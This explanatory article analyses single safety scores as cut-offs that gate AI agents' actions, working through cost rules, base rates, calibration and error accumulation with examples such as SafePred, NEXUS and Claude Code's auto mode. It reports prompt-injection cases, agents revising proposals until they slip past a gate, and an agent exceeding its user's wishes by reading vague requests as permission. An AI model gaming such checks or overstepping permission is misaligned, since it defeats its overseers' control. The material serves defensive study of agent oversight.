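# Single safety scores as decision thresholds for AI agents

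## What does it mean to let one safety score decide what an agent may do?

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, software or a robot body, often over many steps. Some of these actions are hard to undo, such as sending a payment or deleting a folder, so developers add checks after the agent chooses an action and before the action takes effect. One such check uses a safety score, a single number that estimates how safe the proposed action would be. A scorer, which may be another model or a set of rules, assigns the score, and the action goes ahead only if the score reaches a fixed cut-off.

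Suppose a small company runs an office agent that sends messages, moves files and makes payments. The agent fills in a form to pay a supplier's invoice. Before any money moves, a scorer reads the proposed payment and returns a score, s, between 0 and 1, where a higher number means a safer action. The payment passes if s is at least τ (tau), a threshold the company has chosen, so raising τ makes the check stricter. Some published systems score risk instead, so a higher number means a less safe action. If a risk score r is between 0 and 1, s = 1 − r converts it to a safety score.

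The check makes a false block when it stops payment of a genuine invoice, and a missed harm occurs when it lets a forged one be paid. Raising τ can stop more actions but never fewer, so it can reduce missed harms and can add false blocks. Lowering τ does the reverse. The number of each error also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all proposed actions that are harmful. If one invoice in a thousand is forged, there are 999 genuine invoices the check could wrongly block for every forgery it could catch. The best τ depends on this rate, on how serious each kind of error is, and on how well the score tracks harm.

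### One pass through a gate

A gate blocks any action that scores below the threshold τ. Suppose an invoice arrives by email with a new bank account number, and the agent proposes to pay £4,000 into that account. The scorer takes the proposal and any other information its designers provide, such as the task, the last few steps and the company's rules, and returns 0.2. The company has set τ at 0.3. The gate compares only these two numbers, without using any other information about the invoice, so it blocks the payment and returns it to the agent. The agent then proposes a message asking the supplier's known contact about the new account. The message scores 0.9, so it is sent.

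Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEPRED*, set out a full version of this loop for computer-using agents, which work a desktop or a browser by clicking and typing as a person would. Their scorer tries to look ahead. Clearing out old logs may pass for harmless tidying, yet it can leave a later audit with nothing to trace, and a check that examines only the present screen will miss that. The procedure runs as follows:

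1. The agent proposes one or more candidate actions (one, in the experiments).
2. A language model in the role of a "world model" receives the current screen as text, the candidate action, the task, the safety policies, the current plan and up to seven recent steps. It predicts in words what the action will change at once and how it will affect the task later on.
3. The same model checks its predictions against the policies, lists those that the action would violate and explains why.
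4. A fixed rule converts the list of violations into a risk number r.
5. Every candidate with r at or below the cut-off counts as safe, and the agent executes one of them.
6. If no candidate qualifies, the world model writes guidance on what was wrong, the agent revises its plan, and the loop starts again, up to a maximum number of attempts.

Chen and colleagues use a risk cut-off of 0.7 in the cases they print. If the safety score s is 1 − r, where r is the risk, their rule r ≤ 0.7 becomes s ≥ 0.3, so the safety threshold τ is 0.3.

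In one of those cases, which resembles the office agent's work, an agent had to set tab stops in a document that contained a planted instruction to email the user's login credentials to an outside address. The agent proposed to open a mail page and send that address a copy of its task instructions. This action scored s = 0.2, so the gate blocked it. The agent then proposed a click on the Format menu, which scored 1.0 and ran. In another case, an agent stuck in a loop proposed to click an "Edit bookmark" button that had already failed to help. That wasted click got the same 0.2 as the data leak, because one of the policies requires every action to advance the task. All four rejected actions in the printed cases score 0.2 and all four corrected ones score 1.0, so any τ above 0.2 would have produced the same eight decisions. These cases are hand-picked successes, and the score may take other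 values elsewhere, but when scores are this far apart, choosing the threshold precisely makes little difference.

The published procedure also leaves two things unclear. According to the main text, a fixed rule computes the risk score, but the world model's sample output already contains a risk score of 0.8, so a reader cannot tell which of them sets it. The algorithm also doesn't specify what happens when the attempts run out, which matters a good deal for a payment. A company could drop the task or hand it to a person. If the software ran the final proposal anyway, the gate would only cause a delay.

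The agent in these tests was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The loop raised the share of tasks in which it followed the policies from 87 to 99 percent on OS-Harm, a benchmark of desktop tasks, and from 54.8 to 97.6 percent on WASP, where attackers plant instructions in web pages. A language model judged compliance. The tests assume the agent has no malicious aims, so any violations come from planted text or poor reasoning.

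Chen and colleagues also had their system label single steps from recorded WASP runs, which comes closer to measuring the two errors. It wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of the safe steps and labelled 90.6 percent of all steps correctly. They don't report the share of unsafe steps it missed, but that share must be above 9.4 percent. The overall error rate of 9.4 percent is a weighted average of the rates on safe and unsafe steps, and the rate on safe steps is lower than that.

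### The same number as gate, advice or feedback

Instead of enforcing the score, the company could show the agent the 0.2 and let it decide, which makes the score advisory. The agent may then pay the invoice anyway, either for a bad reason or for a good one, such as a signed letter about the new account in a folder that the scorer never received. The agent may also trust an advisory score too much. For example, it might pay a forged invoice because the invoice scored 0.9, despite having the supplier's warning about forgeries in its inbox. This is overreliance, which means following a score when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. A gate prevents the agent from overriding a correct low score, but a wrong score below τ also stops the payment, whatever the agent has found. Whether enforcing or advising is safer needs to be tested by experiment.

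The score can also serve as feedback that sends an action back for repair. A bare number is of little help for this, because the agent cannot tell from 0.2 whether the amount, the account or the timing caused the trouble. SafePred therefore also explains which policy the action would break, what would happen next, and what to try instead. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of this guidance by removing it on the 44 OS-Harm tasks with delayed risks. The agent kept to the policies on all 44 but finished only 7. The full system seems to have finished 11. (The paper prints 35 percent beside this comparison, but that is the result for all 100 tasks, and 24 of those 35 successes came from the 56 tasks with immediate risks.) The difference of four tasks is small, but it fits the expectation that blocking keeps an agent out of trouble while an explanation helps it get the work done.

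### Scores for actions and scores for agents

The score s belongs to one action at one moment. Other researchers give a number to an agent as a whole, and they call that a safety score too. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, apply a framework named BOA, which scores a deployment configuration: the model, the way it samples its words, the task prompt, the tools and surroundings, the judge that labels outcomes, and a limit on how unlikely a course of action may be and still count. Because a language model samples its output at random, the same agent with the same request may act differently on Tuesday than it did on Monday. BOA searches through the courses of action open to the agent and reports

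S = (probability of the counted courses that the judge labels safe) ÷ (probability of all counted courses).

Suppose the office agent, asked to settle the invoice, pays the supplier's old account with probability 0.60, asks for confirmation with probability 0.30 and pays the forged account with probability 0.05. The remaining 0.05 is spread over actions that are each too unlikely to count. Then S = (0.60 + 0.30) ÷ 0.95, or about 0.95.

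That figure may help the company choose between two models or decide whether to deploy the agent at all. The company cannot use it to decide what to do with the payment now waiting at the bank, because S is 0.95 whether the agent picked the old account or the forged one this time. Likewise, a clean run on Monday does not show what the agent would do on other runs. Lin and colleagues tested four open-weight models on 72 prompts. On some of these prompts, all four models looked safe when they always chose the most likely next word. When the search included less likely continuations, Llama-3.1 70B, the best of the four on those prompts, still averaged only 0.88.

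BOA's score has its own weaknesses. The judge is itself a language model, and tool calls too malformed to execute count as safe, which Lin and colleagues acknowledge can make an error-prone agent look safer than it is. The meaning of τ also matters when comparing papers. In BOA, it is the minimum likelihood required of a course of action, and the definition sets no cut-off on S.

### Why the score is a proxy

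A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about. The company cares whether the payment will do harm, but nobody can measure that before the payment runs, so the scorer measures a proxy. SafePred uses several: predicted consequences stand in for real ones, violations of a written policy for harm, and one number for the list of violations. Chen and colleagues warn that an ambiguous policy can spoil the result even when the prediction is accurate. SafePred's number expresses how severe the predicted risk is, not how likely the action is to be harmless. A score of 0.3 would mean a 30 percent chance of being harmless only if the scorer were calibrated, so that about 30 of every 100 actions with that score turned out harmless.

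Thomas and Uminsky (2020) argue in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* that any metric is just a proxy, and they retell a medical example. Two researchers looked for the entries in patients' records that best predicted a stroke, and found accidental injury and colonoscopy near the top. The records showed who had gone to a doctor, been tested and received the billing code for a stroke, not everyone who had suffered one, so the model had largely identified people who use a lot of health care. A scorer trained on a company's past incident reports could go wrong similarly by learning which actions people tend to report.

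Using a proxy for control adds a further problem, now known as Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a paper for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney (Goodhart 1975, in *Problems of monetary management*) that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Central banks had adopted as targets the measures of the money supply with the steadiest link to incomes, and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of those links had broken, and the break seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. In an encyclopedia entry, which a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he described the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line". Thomas and Uminsky credit the later, popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

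A gate on payments can fail in three ways, and fixing one may not fix another. The simplest failure is a badly placed cut-off. The scorer may rank forged invoices below genuine ones quite reliably, but the company may have set τ so low that most forgeries pass, or so high that staff have to release many genuine payments by hand. Moving τ fixes this without changing the score.

Another fault is that the score can omit information relevant to the decision. For example, two genuine invoices for the same amount might both have s = 0.8, even though paying one of them today would empty the account that must cover Friday's wages. If the balance isn't an input to the scorer, no value of τ will allow one payment and block the other.

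Gaming is a different failure, in which proposals change in ways that raise s without reducing the harm. An agent can do this without ill intent, through trial and error, if it keeps revising until something passes. People also game targets. Thomas and Uminsky recount that when England's hospitals had to meet targets for emergency waiting times, official figures had 90 percent of patients seen within four hours, but only 69 percent of patients in a survey said they were seen in that time.

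## How does the threshold trade false blocks against missed harms?

A badly placed cut-off is the easiest of these failures to study because the scorer stays fixed and only τ changes. If the company can estimate how bad each kind of error is, a short calculation gives the best cut-off.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a proposed action is harmful, given its score. Let C_harm be the cost of a missed harm and C_block the cost of a false block, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If the gate lets the action run, the expected cost is p × C_harm. If it blocks the action, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_block. Blocking is cheaper when

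p × C_harm > (1 − p) × C_block,

which rearranges to

p > C_block ÷ (C_block + C_harm).

Suppose releasing a genuine invoice that the gate has stopped takes £20 of staff time, and paying a forged £4,000 invoice loses the whole sum. The threshold is then 20 ÷ (20 + 4,000), or about 0.5 percent, so the company should stop the payment if the chance of forgery is above about 1 in 200. Nearly all the payments it stops close to that threshold will be genuine. For a £40 invoice, the threshold is 20 ÷ 60, so the company should pay unless the chance of forgery exceeds one in three. A single probability cut-off therefore suits every payment only if the cost of a false block and the loss from a forgery are always in the same ratio.

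The gate receives s, though, not p. Bayes' theorem connects them. Write π for the base rate, f_harm(s) for how common the score s is among harmful actions, and f_safe(s) for how common it is among harmless ones. Then

p ÷ (1 − p) = [π ÷ (1 − π)] × [f_harm(s) ÷ f_safe(s)].

The last factor is the likelihood ratio. Substituting this into the cost rule gives a rule about scores, the same one that signal detection theory gives a radar operator who must decide whether a blip is an aircraft. Block when

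f_harm(s) ÷ f_safe(s) > (C_block ÷ C_harm) × (1 − π) ÷ π.

This amounts to a single cut-off on s only if the likelihood ratio falls steadily as s rises. If some forgeries are polished enough to outscore most genuine invoices, the ratio rises again at the top of the scale. The rule with the lowest expected loss would then also block payments with very high scores, which a gate with one τ cannot do.

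### A worked example

Suppose that the scores of harmless actions follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) centred on 2, that the scores of harmful actions follow one centred on 0, and that both curves have a standard deviation of 1. One percent of proposed actions are harmful. These scores can fall below 0 or rise above 1, which doesn't matter, since a cut-off needs only an ordering. The likelihood ratio at score s is e^(2 − 2s). It equals 1 halfway between the two centres and shrinks as the score rises. Setting it equal to the right-hand side of the rule and solving for s gives

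τ = 1 − ½ ln(99 × C_block ÷ C_harm).

| Cost of a missed harm, in false blocks | Block when p exceeds | τ | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions missed | Errors in 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −1.30 | 0.05% | 90% | 5 false blocks, 90 missed harms |
| 50 | 2% | 0.66 | 9% | 25.5% | 890 false blocks, 26 missed harms |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2.16 | 56% | 1.6% | 5,565 false blocks, 2 missed harms |

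If a missed harm counts as much as a false block, the best threshold blocks very few actions. A typical harmful action scores 0, but harm is so rare that an action with that score is still 93 percent likely to be harmless. An action is more likely to be harmful than harmless only if it scores below −1.30. Over 10,000 actions, there are 100 missed harms with no gate, and about 95 missed harms and false blocks combined with the best one.

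At 50 to 1, a gate with τ at 0.66 reduces the cost from 5,000 to about 2,170. At 1,000 to 1, τ lies above the average score of a harmless action, so the gate stops more than half of the agent's legitimate work. The cost is about 7,100, which is still lower than the 9,900 for blocking everything or the 100,000 for blocking nothing, but the company might reasonably question whether the agent is worth running.

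A company can also set the threshold too strictly. If a missed harm is as bad as 50 false blocks and the company still uses the strict τ of 2.16, its total loss is about 5,640, more than with no gate at all.

The base rate affects the best τ as strongly as the weights given to the two kinds of error do. With the weights held at 50 to 1, the best τ rises from 0.66 to 1.86 if one action in ten is harmful, and falls to −0.50 if one in a thousand is. Tests of gates usually contain a far higher proportion of attacks than ordinary use does, so a threshold that minimises weighted errors on the test set will probably be too strict in practice.

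Researchers often compare gates by a single figure that doesn't state how much worse a missed harm is than a false block. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) summarises each model by Youden's J, the share of hazards caught minus the share of harmless actions blocked. *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* (Yeon, Cinus and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of difference for chat models, subtracting the rate of needless refusals from the rate of justified ones. Both figures give a percentage point of either error the same weight. When 1 percent of actions are harmful, a percentage point of the harmless ones contains 99 times as many actions as a percentage point of the harmful ones, so equal weighting treats a missed harm as 99 times as bad as a false block. In the example, J is highest at τ = 1, where both error rates are near 16 percent,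 but this is the best threshold only if that ratio is exactly right.

### Why most blocks can be wrong

Suppose a gate catches 90 percent of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 5 percent of harmless ones. If 100 of 10,000 actions are harmful, it blocks 90 harmful actions and 495 harmless ones, so about 15 percent of its blocks are correct. If only 10 of the 10,000 are harmful, the gate's error rates stay the same, but it makes about 509 blocks, of which 9, or less than 2 percent, are correct.

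If 1 percent of actions are harmful, the gate can wrongly block at most 90 of the 9,900 harmless actions, or about 0.9 percent, for at least half of its blocks to be right. A developer who sees "5 percent false positives" on a test set that is half attacks would not guess that the rate has to be this low.

A gate can be worth using even when most of its blocks are wrong, as long as a false block does little damage. If a missed harm is as bad as 50 false blocks, this gate's 495 false blocks and 10 missed harms are together as bad as 995 false blocks. That is about a fifth of the damage the company would suffer without the gate, which would equal 5,000 false blocks.

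### Errors over many steps and many rules

Agents work in long sequences of actions. If a gate wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless steps and its errors are independent, the probability that a harmless 50-step task has no false blocks is 0.99^50, or about 0.605. The gate therefore interrupts about 39 percent of such tasks. The average is half a false block per task whether or not the errors are independent, but if the errors cluster in a few unusual tasks, the gate interrupts fewer tasks overall.

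Suppose the company wants to interrupt no more than 1 percent of harmless 50-step tasks. The gate can then falsely block at most about 0.02 percent of steps, or one in 5,000. In the normal-distribution example, that requires a τ of −1.54, at which the gate misses 94 percent of harmful actions. A threshold that looks reasonable for single actions can be unusable for long tasks, and the scorer may not be good enough for any threshold to work for both.

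The chance that harm gets past the gate also depends on how many harmful steps a plan needs and how many attempts the agent gets. At τ = 0.66 the gate misses a quarter of harmful actions. If the misses were independent, a plan that needs three harmful steps would get all of them through less than 2 percent of the time, and an agent with three attempts at a single harmful step would get it through at least once about 59 percent of the time. Repeated attempts at one step are unlikely to be independent, because a scorer tends to give similar proposals similar scores, so the 59 percent figure is probably too high when the attempts differ little.

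One way to reduce the false blocks is to set the threshold using whole tasks rather than single steps. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a gate that uses a small neural network to compute a new risk score from the agent's history at every step. It takes runs known to be safe, finds the worst score in each, and sets the threshold so that only a chosen fraction of those runs would cross it. With 99 safe runs and a target of 5 percent, τ is the fifth-lowest of the 99 worst scores. Each run counts once, however many steps it has, so the calculation doesn't assume that steps are independent, but it does assume that future tasks will resemble the collected ones.

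Errors also accumulate across checks on a single action. Beno's company, Agent Approve, sells a gate for coding agents, which write software and run commands on a programmer's computer. The gate scores every action against many rules, such as "permanently deletes data", and any one rule can stop the action. Beno tested it with 23 rules and a cut-off of 0.5 on each. Jev 1.14, one of the strongest models, gave false alarms on only 2.49 percent of the rule checks that should have come out clean, but it interrupted 77 of 252 entirely harmless actions, or 30.6 percent.

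Independent errors at that rate would have interrupted about 44 percent, so the false alarms seem to cluster on particular actions. (The comparison is rough, because the 2.49 percent also includes checks on actions that broke some other rule.)

Beno then added examples and counterexamples to the one-sentence rules and left the cut-off at 0.5. False alarms per rule fell to 0.83 percent and interruptions fell to 12 of the 252 harmless actions, or 4.8 percent, while the share of hazards caught rose from 89.3 to 98.2 percent. Moving a threshold cannot reduce both kinds of error at once, so this gain came from better scores. Better scores would also reduce both errors in the worked example. If the two curves stood 3 apart instead of 2, the best gate at 50 to 1 would block 4 percent of harmless actions instead of 9 percent, and miss 10 percent of harmful ones instead of 25.5 percent.

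The size of Beno's improvement deserves some caution because GPT-6 wrote the test actions, and the longer rules spell out distinctions that the labellers had used but the short definitions left out. Part of the gain may come from telling the model how the labellers decided, which is more useful to a company with a settled policy than to one without. On 60 harmless actions from scenarios written later, the longer rules cut Jev 1.14's interruptions from 15 to 4, and they reduced interruptions for 21 of the 23 models tested.

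### When a score is a probability

The cost rule needs a probability, but a scorer can rank actions very well without providing one. For example, a scorer might give every harmless action a higher score than every harmful one. If all its scores, which lie between 0 and 1, are squared, the order stays the same, and squaring the threshold too keeps every decision the same. But 0.9 has become 0.81 and 0.5 has become 0.25, so at most one of the two versions can be calibrated. A company that treats 0.81 as an 81 percent chance of safety and puts it into the cost formula may set its threshold far too high or too low.

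The company doesn't need calibrated scores if it can try different values of τ on a representative sample of past actions, count the false blocks and missed harms, and add up their costs. It does need them when the costs vary from one payment to the next, or when several scores have to be put on the same scale.

If a classifier's confidence is poorly calibrated, raising the threshold may not reduce false blocks. *Parallax* (2026) describes a gate that, at its strictest setting, blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions. Fourteen of those blocks came from a classifier that labelled ordinary file writes, deletions, emails and web requests as attacks, each with a confidence of 1.00. It had learned from the text of planted instructions, which looks different from agents' actions. Raising the confidence required for a block would not have prevented any of the fourteen. The default setting passes those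 kinds of action to a language model instead. That setting blocked none of the 50, although with so small a sample the true false-block rate could still be around 6 percent.

Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *NEXUS*, show how developers can turn a raw score into something closer to a probability. NEXUS checks an agent's plan before any tool runs. Its learned component is a logistic regression, a formula that combines nine features of the plan, among them the number of steps and whether any step is irreversible, into one risk score. To rescale it, Hossain and colleagues used Platt scaling, which passes the raw output x through an S-shaped curve,

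r = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ax + b)),

and chooses a and b to fit the outcomes of examples set aside for the purpose. When a is positive, the curve always rises, so the ranking of the plans doesn't change.

Rescaling reduced the expected calibration error from 0.085 to 0.013. This error is the average gap between the predicted risk and the share of plans that were unsafe, calculated within bins of predictions and weighted by bin size. The paper's text calls 0.013 the lowest value of the methods tried, but its results give 0.012 for isotonic regression, which fits a staircase instead of a smooth curve. The difference hardly matters with 128 test plans spread over 15 bins. A larger worry is that some of the training, validation and test sets may overlap, because their reported sizes of 300, 63 and 128 plans add up to more than the 428 in the whole benchmark.

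Even a perfectly calibrated score belongs to one base rate. Of the 128 test plans, 103 were unsafe, a base rate of 80 percent. A plan with a risk of 0.70 (a safety score of 0.30) is therefore slightly safer than the average plan in that collection. Suppose the company uses the same scorer where 1 percent of plans are harmful. Bayes' theorem lets it correct the score by dividing out the old odds and multiplying in the new ones:

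(0.70 ÷ 0.30) ÷ (103 ÷ 25) × (1 ÷ 99) ≈ 0.0057.

At those odds, the company would be blocking plans that looked 70 percent likely to do harm when the probability in its own office was only about 0.6 percent. The correction assumes that harmful and harmless plans in the office each score like their counterparts in the benchmark, which may not be true either.

A threshold set on one group of tasks can produce many more false alarms on another. Lin, Yu and colleagues set DreamGuard's thresholds on one benchmark, SafetyDrift, where the gate then raised false alarms on 3.7 percent of safe test runs. With the same thresholds, the rate rose to 9.8, 13.6 and 29.4 percent on three other benchmarks. The 3.7 percent figure is itself uncertain because it may represent a single run, since every false-alarm rate they report for SafetyDrift, including those of rival gates, is a multiple of 1/27. They suggest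 recalibrating on data from the setting where the gate will be used, which a company can do only after it has collected and labelled some.

### A threshold with nothing to decide

Hossain and colleagues also publish a threshold sweep, which records missed harms and false blocks at different cut-offs. At every setting, NEXUS stopped 94.2 percent of unsafe plans (97 of 103) and 4 percent of safe ones (1 of 25).

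The curve is flat because the score has very little effect on whether a plan gets through. NEXUS also applies nine fixed rules and scans the plan for things like passwords and suspicious addresses, and these checks catch the unsafe plans without the score. The learned score mostly decides whether a plan that breaks exactly one critical rule is blocked outright or sent to the user for confirmation. As the cut-offs moved, NEXUS picked the right response between roughly 59 and 67 percent of the time, but the two error rates did not change. Hossain and colleagues say this is because the rules fire on every unsafe plan, although six of the 103 got through.

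With a cut-off at 0.30, the calibrated safety score alone blocked 37.9 percent of unsafe plans and no safe ones. It missed the other 62.1 percent even though it was the best-calibrated part of the system. Calibration makes a score reflect uncertainty accurately, but it doesn't add information missing from the nine features, such as whether a plan exceeds its budget.

NEXUS has a cost formula too, and it differs from the rule above in one respect. It charges for unsafe plans that run and for safe plans that don't, and then adds a fee for each intervention whether or not it was justified: 0.1 for asking the agent to revise, 0.3 for asking the user and 1 for a block. If λ_s, λ_o and λ_c are the weights on these three charges, blocking beats allowing when

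p > (λ_o + λ_c) ÷ (λ_o + λ_s).

When λ_c is zero, this is the earlier rule in different notation. Hossain and colleagues keep λ_c at 1 and try 25 combinations of the other two weights. In five of those, λ_s is also 1, which makes the right-hand side 1, so blocking never has a lower expected loss than letting the plan run, even when harm is certain. They report the same best thresholds for all 25 combinations but warn that the trade-off would return in a workload with more borderline plans.

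### Error rates of a gate in use

The most complete public figures for a working gate are for Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. Claude Code originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Its "auto mode" replaces most of those requests with an automatic check, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports the rates of false blocks and missed harms at two levels of strictness.

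Edits inside the project folder and actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, pass without a check. A language model examines everything else in two stages. In the first, it answers only yes or no, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, a second stage reasons about the same material before deciding. The wording of the instruction serves a similar purpose to a numerical τ, which this system doesn't have.

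| Setting | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions missed | Blocks that are right, if 1% of actions are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 10% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 68% |

The first two columns are Anthropic's figures, and the last is calculated from them. The false-block rates come from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. The miss rates come from only 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, so the measured 17 percent is compatible with a true rate of about 9 to 30 percent. If errors were independent, the first stage alone would interrupt almost 99 percent of harmless 50-step tasks, and the full system would interrupt 18 percent.

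Whether the second stage is worth adding depends on how much worse a missed harm is than a false block. The stage lowers the false-block rate by 8.1 percentage points and raises the missed-harm rate by 10.4 points. If 1 percent of actions are harmful, it is worth adding unless a missed harm is more than about 77 times as bad as a false block. If one action in a thousand is harmful, the break-even ratio is about 780.

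A false block in auto mode causes little delay, because Claude receives the refusal with a reason and usually finds another way. But the system stops and calls the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, and at a false-block rate of 8.5 percent, a harmless session would reach twenty after roughly 235 checked actions. Without counting these interruptions, the stricter setting looks better than Anthropic's choice. If each false block wasted ten seconds, 780 of them would waste a little over two hours, and deleting a production database does far more damage than that.

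In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but treated a vague request as permission. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tests this weakness with 128 prompts that make the user's aim clear but leave open which files or machines the request covers, or how much damage is acceptable.

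The gate did much worse there, with a miss rate of 81 percent according to *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, Machine Heart's summary of the test. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous cases, so the figure doesn't estimate how often the gate fails in ordinary use, just as Anthropic's 17 percent doesn't estimate how often it fails on hard cases. Part of the problem was also outside the classifier. According to Machine Heart, 93 of the 253 actions that changed something were file edits that never reached the classifier, so no threshold could have stopped them.

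Anthropic has since strengthened the gate and made it the default for most individual and team subscriptions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the gate with synthetic cases. After Anthropic gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public, the miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. The announcement gives no false-block rate before or after, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from better scores and how much, if any, came from a stricter gate.

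In another test, by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent with planted instructions succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The programmer Willison (2026) welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation. With the permission checks off, the attacks still succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in only 0.09 percent of attempts, or about two in 2,160 if the average covers the same three models. The test therefore reveals little about the gate, because the models left it almost nothing to catch.

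### What frequent alarms do to the people who answer them

The calculations so far weight each additional false block equally. This is inaccurate when a person has to answer approval prompts, because people who see many harmless ones begin to approve without reading. Anthropic's engineers call this approval fatigue.

Users approved 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts in the earlier of two accounts and 97 percent in the later one. These rates alone are weak evidence that users approve prompts without reading them. If 99 prompts in 100 concern harmless commands, a user who reads every word will approve 99 percent of them. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude shows them, which is more informative because it indicates that they are willing to say no.

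Better evidence comes from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code in a practice environment. One permission prompt in each session showed a plainly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed level.

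The testers had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomized how late in the session the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, the testers who saw the prompt late may have differed from those who saw it early. The comparison also covers only missed harms, so a gate that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent.

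Even so, the decline matters for anyone who plans to send a gate's alarms to a person. The gate in the earlier example makes 585 blocks in 10,000 actions, and 90 of them are right. If each block goes to a staff member who refuses 13.6 percent of dangerous requests, the company stops about 12 of its 100 harmful actions instead of the 90 the gate caught. If the reviewer is tired and refuses only 5 percent, it stops four or five. Staff might well pay more attention to 585 alarms than Anthropic's testers did to a prompt at every turn, but 495 of those alarms would still be false. Raising τ to catch a few more forgeries adds false alarms, and past some point these could make reviewers miss more harm than the stricter threshold catches.

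Users can also turn off the prompts. Anthropic found that by June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Those sessions have no false blocks, but every harmful action that the prompts might have stopped goes ahead.

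## What does a single score leave out of the decision?

Suppose the office agent proposes to delete a temporary file and then wire £50,000 to a supplier. The scorer is well calibrated and puts the chance of harm at 2 percent for each action, so both have s = 0.98. If the deletion is a mistake, someone spends £2 worth of time recreating the file, and blocking it wrongly wastes about £1. By the cost rule, the company should allow the deletion unless the chance of harm exceeds one in three. A mistaken transfer loses £50,000 and a false block costs £20 of staff time, so the company should stop the transfer if the chance of harm exceeds 0.04 percent. The company should therefore allow the deletion and stop the transfer, but no single τ does both because the two actions have the same score.

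The company could use expected loss instead of probability. The expected loss is 4 pence for the file and £1,000 for the transfer, so one cut-off can separate them. But a £1,000 payment that is certain to be fraudulent also has an expected loss of £1,000. The company should refuse that payment, whereas it should phone the supplier about the transfer, which is 98 percent likely to be fine. The size of the possible loss matters too, because losing £50,000 at once might bankrupt a company that could survive fifty separate losses of £1,000.

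The answer also depends on whether the company can undo the action. If the bank recalls nine in ten mistaken transfers when a customer reports them within an hour, the expected loss falls from £1,000 to £100. The loss falls only if someone notices the mistake in time, which the scorer can't predict from the proposed transfer.

The score also doesn't show what the scorer's estimate is based on. A figure of 2 percent might come from thousands of similar transfers, or it might be a guess about a supplier unlike any the scorer has seen. If the company can only run or block the transfer, this makes no difference, because the expected cost of each choice depends only on the average probability. It matters when the company can find out more. Blocking the transfer has an expected cost of £19.60, so if a £5 phone call would settle whether the bank details are genuine, the company should pay for the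 call instead. If the 2 percent reflects something the supplier couldn't tell them either, the call wastes £5, but the score is still 0.98.

### Probability and severity as two scores

Google gives developers filters that score probability and severity separately. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, each response from a Gemini model gets two scores in each of four categories, such as harassment and dangerous content. One is the probability that the response belongs to the category, and the other is how severe the harm might be. Both scores range from 0 to 1, and Google sorts each into four levels: negligible, low, medium and high. In an example from Google's *Safety settings*, "The robot punched me" might be more likely to count as unsafe, while "The robot slashed me up" might describe more severe harm.

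For each category, the developer chooses the level at which blocking starts and one of two blocking methods. The first method uses only the probability score, while the second blocks a response if either the probability or the severity score reaches the chosen level. In Google's sample of a blocked response, dangerous content has a high probability (0.95) and a medium severity (0.43). If blocking were set to start at "high", the probability alone would be enough to block the response.

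The either-score method keeps more information than one number would, but it compares each score with its own cut-off, while the cost rule uses the product of probability and severity. With the level set to "high", a response with a probability of 0.7 and a severity of 0.4 would pass, since similar values in Google's samples count as medium. A response with a probability of 0.1 and a severity of 0.9 would presumably be blocked for its severity. If the severity score were proportional to the cost of the harm, the response that passes would have about three times the expected cost of the blocked one (0.28 against 0.09).

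Developers can also leave severity out of the blocking decision without meaning to. Google's cloud console and the Gemini API described in *Safety settings* both block on probability alone. For the cloud API, Google's filter guide says the default method uses both scores, but Google's API reference says the default is probability. On recent Gemini models, the filters are off by default. Google's *Safety (Responsible AI)* also warns that the filters can block harmless text and miss harmful text, and that developers cannot adjust much beyond the thresholds. These filters show that a product can report both scores, but they judge text, so they aren't evidence that using both makes an agent's payments safer.

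### Influence and permission

A small, easily reversed payment can still be one that nobody asked for. Instructions planted in outside text, such as emails and web pages, can lead an agent to propose such a payment, so some guardrails estimate what led to each proposal. CausalArmor, for example, removes the user's request and each piece of outside text in turn, estimates how much support the action loses each time, and compares the loss for the request with the losses for the outside text. A low score means that outside text had more influence than the request, which is a plausible sign of an attack.

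But agents also look things up for legitimate reasons. If a user asks the agent to pay Alice without giving her account number, the agent has to fetch the number with a banking tool. The tool's output then influences the payment, although the user chose who gets the money.

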